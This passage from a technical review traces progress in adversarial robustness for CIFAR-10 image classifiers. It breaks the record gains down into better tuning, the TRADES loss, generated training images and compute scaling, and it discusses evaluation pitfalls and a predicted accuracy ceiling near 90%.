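| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 57.20% | WRN-70-16 | none | 10 million |
| 2021 | Gowal and colleagues | 66.11% | WRN-70-16 | 100 million | 100 million |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 70.69% | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 100 million |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | WRN-94-16 | 300 million | 500 million |
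| 2025 | Wu and colleagues | 74.97% | ViT-L/2 (transformer) | 50 million | 500 million |

Later in 2023, a redesigned WRN-70-16 raised the record slightly, to 71.07%. Neither 2018 nor 2022 brought a new one.

Networks trained on extra photographs led for a few years, with robust accuracy of 59.53% in 2019, 65.88% in 2020 and 66.58% in 2021. Many of those photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection since withdrawn because it contained offensive pictures. Networks trained on generated images took the lead in 2023.

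The loss function changed much less than the data, and no record in the table came from a loss newer than TRADES. The record networks of 2019, 2020, 2023, 2024 and 2025 all used TRADES, with $\beta = 5$ for Wang and colleagues and for Bartoldson and colleagues, and $\beta = 3$ for the transformer. The 2021 paper describes its method using the PGD-AT loss, applied to a mixture of real and generated images.

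*VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models on the leaderboard, none published after 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the Bartoldson network first. The transformer's 74.97% therefore comes from its own paper rather than the leaderboard.

The leaderboard entry for MeanSparse has a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%, but that score is misleading. MeanSparse adds an operation to the finished Bartoldson network. When the attack approximates that operation in its gradient calculation, accuracy drops to 73.10%, lower than the network's accuracy without the operation. Another entry's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the attack included perturbations made for the network it was based on. AutoAttack works well for ordinary adversarially trained networks, but additions like these can inflate its scores.

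### The same network without extra images

The leaderboard mixes so many networks and datasets that Pan and Yao say the field has a crisis of comparability. A fairer comparison includes only the 20 entries that use a WRN-34-10 and no additional images, one of which is the original PGD-AT network.

The best score in this group rose 14 points, from 44.04% in 2017 to 53.08% in 2019, 56.17% in 2020, 56.94% in 2021 and 58.04% in 2022. Two entries from 2024 scored lower, at 57.30% and 57.09%. PGD-AT reaches 52.19% on the same network with the settings of Pang and colleagues, so 8.2 of the 14 points require no new method. New methods probably added less than the remaining 5.9 points, because general techniques such as weight averaging could account for some of that gain.

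Of the 19 other methods in the group, eight score below this retuned PGD-AT network, although three of those are mainly meant to speed up training. Four more, including the released TRADES network, score between retuned PGD-AT and retuned TRADES, which scores 53.83%. The remaining seven, all from 2020 or later, score above both.

Even with larger networks, the best leaderboard score without additional images has risen only from 57.20% in October 2020 to 58.09% now. In the same period, the record with generated images passed it by more than 15 points.

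New methods may have contributed slightly more on CIFAR-100. On RobustBench, the best robust accuracy for a WRN-34-10 trained without additional images rose from 28.86% in 2020 to 32.52% in 2024. The 2024 entry also uses AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen image transformations, and scores 31.91% without it. Here too, the largest gains came with generated images, which Wang and colleagues used to reach 42.67% on a larger network.

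### One way to divide the rise

The table splits the 29.7-point gap between the 2017 network and the Bartoldson network into steps, using the leaderboard scores and the scores of the retuned networks.

| Change | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better settings for PGD-AT | 44.04% | 52.19% | 8.2 |
| TRADES instead of PGD-AT | 52.19% | 53.83% | 1.6 |
| Weight averaging, Swish, larger batches and a larger network | 53.83% | 57.20% | 3.4 |
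| Generated images and ten times as much training | 57.20% | 66.11% | 8.9 |
| Better generated images | 66.11% | 70.69% | 4.6 |
| Smaller network and more images at equal compute | 70.69% | 71.59% | 0.9 |
| Larger network and about seven times the compute | 71.59% | 73.71% | 2.1 |

Changing the loss accounts for about a twentieth of the total rise in robust accuracy. Taking the steps in another order would give different figures, because the gain from each step depends on what was already in place.

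The evidence is better for the first two rows than for the third because they keep the network and the training images fixed. The TRADES row also keeps the main settings fixed. The third row changes the code and several other things at once.

The comparison for better generated images uses the same network, batch size and number of epochs, and Wang and colleagues say they used almost the same pipeline as earlier work. But their diffusion model generates each image for a chosen class, while the 2021 method labelled its images afterwards with an ordinary classifier. More accurate labels may therefore explain some of the 4.6-point gain.

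The row for the first generated images reflects both more images and longer training. Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of the images by training a smaller transformer for 1,000 epochs in every run and varying only the share of generated images. Accuracy under 40-step PGD rose from 56.85% with no generated images to 73.77% with 90%.

That 17-point difference probably exaggerates the benefit. Wu and colleagues kept the last checkpoint, and without generated images the network trained on each photograph 1,000 times, so it could easily have overfit. Early stopping would presumably have raised the lower score. Transformers also tend to need more data than convolutional networks.

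Even very poor images can help. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the pixels of each class and drew a million blurry images from them. Mixing these images into the training batches raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 54.44% to 55.37%. This gain of 0.9 points is about the same as the one Gowal and colleagues had measured for TRADES a year earlier.

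### Gains that do not add up

A larger network seems to help more when there are more training images. Without additional images, going from a WRN-34-20 to a WRN-70-16 added 0.3 points in the 2020 experiments. With a million generated images, Wang and colleagues gained 2.2 points by going from a WRN-28-10 to a WRN-70-16 and changing nothing else. The contrast is partly unfair because the second comparison starts from a much smaller network.

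Data and training time are even harder to separate. Long runs on the original 50,000 photographs cause robust overfitting, and Wang and colleagues found that their generated images eliminate it. The images therefore make the extra compute useful. Their three results for the WRN-70-16 increase both together:

| Generated images | Epochs | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 400 | 65.54% |
| 5 million | 800 | 67.92% |
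| 50 million | 2,000 | 70.69% |

A WRN-28-10 reached 67.31% robust accuracy with 20 million images and 2,400 epochs, and 67.17% with 50 million images and 1,600 epochs. The 0.14-point difference is within ordinary variation, since five runs of a similar configuration had a standard deviation of 0.12 points. Training longer may have made up for having fewer distinct images.

The TRADES loss's contribution at this scale is unknown. It could be measured directly by comparing one of the recent record holders with a PGD-AT network that used the same architecture, images and compute, but the leaderboard has no such entry. In experiments by Gowal and colleagues with 500,000 extra photographs, TRADES added 1.0 point.

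A newer loss allows a more closely matched comparison. A 2024 method that modifies the Kullback–Leibler term scored 67.73% with a WRN-28-10 and 20 million generated images, compared with 67.31% for Wang and colleagues with the same network and number of images. The 0.4-point gain is larger than the usual variation between runs, but it comes from a single entry for each method. On CIFAR-100, the two methods differ by 0.35 points.

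The transformer's lead also combines the effects of architecture, tuning and compute. With 2,000 epochs, ViT-L/2 scored 72.17%, 1.5 points above the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues at the same training length. Training for 10,000 epochs added the remaining 2.8 points of the lead. For the smaller ViT-B/2, Wu and colleagues tried five values of $\beta$ and reported 71.31% for the best, 0.6 points above the WRN-70-16. At $\beta = 5$, the value Wang and colleagues used, ViT-B/2 scored 70.98%, which halved the lead.

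### Equal robustness for less compute

Comparing scores at different budgets says little about which recipe is better. Bartoldson and colleagues approached this problem by predicting the loss from the size of the network and the number of training images. They trained eight Wide ResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on generated datasets of different sizes and qualities. One of their models of the results is

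$$L = \frac{A}{N^{p}} + \frac{B}{D^{q}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in the network and $D$ is the number of images it processes. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as it sees more images. $E$ is the loss that remains with unlimited amounts of both. $A$, $p$ and $q$ are fitted constants, while $B$ and $E$ also depend on image quality.

They measured quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images that is zero for a perfect match. The FIDs of their datasets ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. After fitting the formula to some of the datasets, they found that it also predicted the loss well on two others.

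Training compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, the size of the network times the number of images it processes. With good images, the formula implies that both should grow at about the same rate, so 100 times as much compute should go to a network about ten times as large, processing about ten times as many images. By this standard, the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues was too large for the number of images it processed.

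Bartoldson and colleagues tested the prediction with a WRN-82-8, which has 79 million weights, compared with the earlier model's 267 million. With the same compute, the smaller model could process about 3.4 times as many images, and its robust accuracy was 71.59%, up from 70.69%. They also report matching the earlier model's robustness with 20% less training compute.

This last result is a useful measure of progress because a larger compute budget can't produce it. A method that needs a bigger network or a longer run to reach a given score uses more compute, so it does worse in the comparison. Better tuning can reduce the compute needed, but that saving is real and available to anyone who adopts the settings. Both recipes use TRADES with the same $\beta$, so gains from better settings can't be mistaken for gains from a new loss.

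The 20% reduction in training compute depends on how well the earlier recipe was tuned. Bartoldson and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and batch size for each dataset size, and a similar search might have reduced the compute needed for the older recipe too. Their best generator was also slightly better than the type Wang and colleagues used, with an FID of 1.65 against 1.82. The reduction applies to a single training run, whereas the whole study took more than $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, roughly 50 times as many as training the earlier record holder.

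### A ceiling near 90%

The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with perfect generated images and unlimited compute. Getting close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, a billion times as many as the largest run so far. An extrapolation that far could easily be wrong, so Bartoldson and colleagues looked for the cause of the limit in the images.

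AutoAttack fooled the study's best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three people and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, tried to classify the perturbed versions. On average, the people got about 64% right, 25 percentage points lower than on the clean versions, and GPT-4 got 44%. If people classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%.

That is close to the predicted ceiling, but the estimate is rough because all three people belonged to the research team and nobody checked the assumption about the other images. The attack was designed to fool the network, so the figure doesn't measure human accuracy under an attack designed to fool people.

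A perfect score may be impossible because attacks on a robust network sometimes make one object look like another, even though a change of 8/255 is supposed to leave the true label intact. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the perturbed images no longer clearly showed their original class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people in the study chose the same wrong class. Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

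The recent gains also look larger if robust accuracy has a ceiling below 100%. If the ceiling is 90%, the rise from 70.69% to 73.71% closed 16% of the remaining gap. Retuning PGD-AT from 44.04% to 52.19% closed 18% of its own remaining gap, although it gained almost three times as many points.

### Do generated images inflate the scores?

Two of the three largest steps in the breakdown depend on generated images. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that these images give networks an unfair advantage. They found that large generated datasets contain images more similar to the test images than the original training photographs are. The test images with the closest matches benefited most from the generated data. Training on only the most similar 1% of generated images could give about the same robustness as training on the full set.

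These findings do not necessarily mean that test data has leaked. The diffusion models behind the 2021 and 2023 records were trained only on the CIFAR-10 training photographs, so they could not have copied test images. A good generator that makes 50 million small pictures of ten kinds of object will produce some that closely resemble many new photographs, including those in the test set. If its pictures would resemble a fresh set of photographs just as closely, the robustness is real. The experiment with 1% also has an advantage, because choosing those images requires looking at the test set.

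*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) found a similar effect using a different measure of closeness. It sorted 6 million generated images into ten groups by how easily a network could tell them from real ones, then trained a ResNet-18 with each group. Robust accuracy differed by up to 4 points between groups and was highest with the most realistic images. This suggests that generated images help when they resemble real photographs in general, as well as when they resemble particular test images.

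A new test set, collected separately from CIFAR-10, would show how much of the gain carries over. Networks trained with extra photographs provide only a partial check, because those photographs come from 80 Million Tiny Images, as CIFAR-10 does, and may also resemble the test set. The same WRN-70-16 gained 8.7 points from them, about as much as from the first generated images.

Generated images can also distort tuning. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) points out that researchers often take their validation images from the data the generator was trained on. The generated training images then resemble the validation images too closely. This could lead researchers to choose poor settings, but it would not by itself raise the test score.

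### Two readings of the record

These results could mean that most of the proposed losses added little. TRADES has stayed at the top since 2019, and the best score without extra images has risen by less than a point since 2020. Several methods once reported as improvements on PGD-AT now score below a well-tuned version of it.

Retuning studies in other fields have reached similar conclusions. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) found that a well-regularised LSTM, a network design from the 1990s, beat more recent designs. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2018) found no evidence that any newer image-generating network it tested was consistently better than the original 2014 version. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared optimisers for language models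 with a carefully tuned standard one, and found that the best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast for small models but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion weights.

Training methods include more than loss functions. The findings that weight decay matters and that a smaller network should see more images improve every later model that uses them. Training on generated images was also an advance. In 2021, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues argued against a common belief that generative models produce too little variety to train good classifiers. Other researchers developed the better diffusion models, but someone still had to show that these models help with robustness.

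Small gains can also add up. The best WRN-34-10 trained without additional images is 4.2 points above retuned TRADES, which is more than TRADES adds to PGD-AT. Newer work also uses diffusion models for more than making images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains classifiers to match a diffusion model's internal representations and reports consistent improvements across datasets.

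Reported results may also underrate some methods, since, as Pang and colleagues warned, poor settings can hide a good idea. With the optimiser and learning rate that Wang and colleagues used for Wide ResNets, the transformer ViT-B/2 reached only 75.06% accuracy on clean images. With the Lion optimiser, it reached 94.35%, and 71.31% under AutoAttack. The same change added only 0.1 points to the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10. Requiring the Wide ResNet settings for every network would therefore have ruled out the transformer, which went on to set the record.
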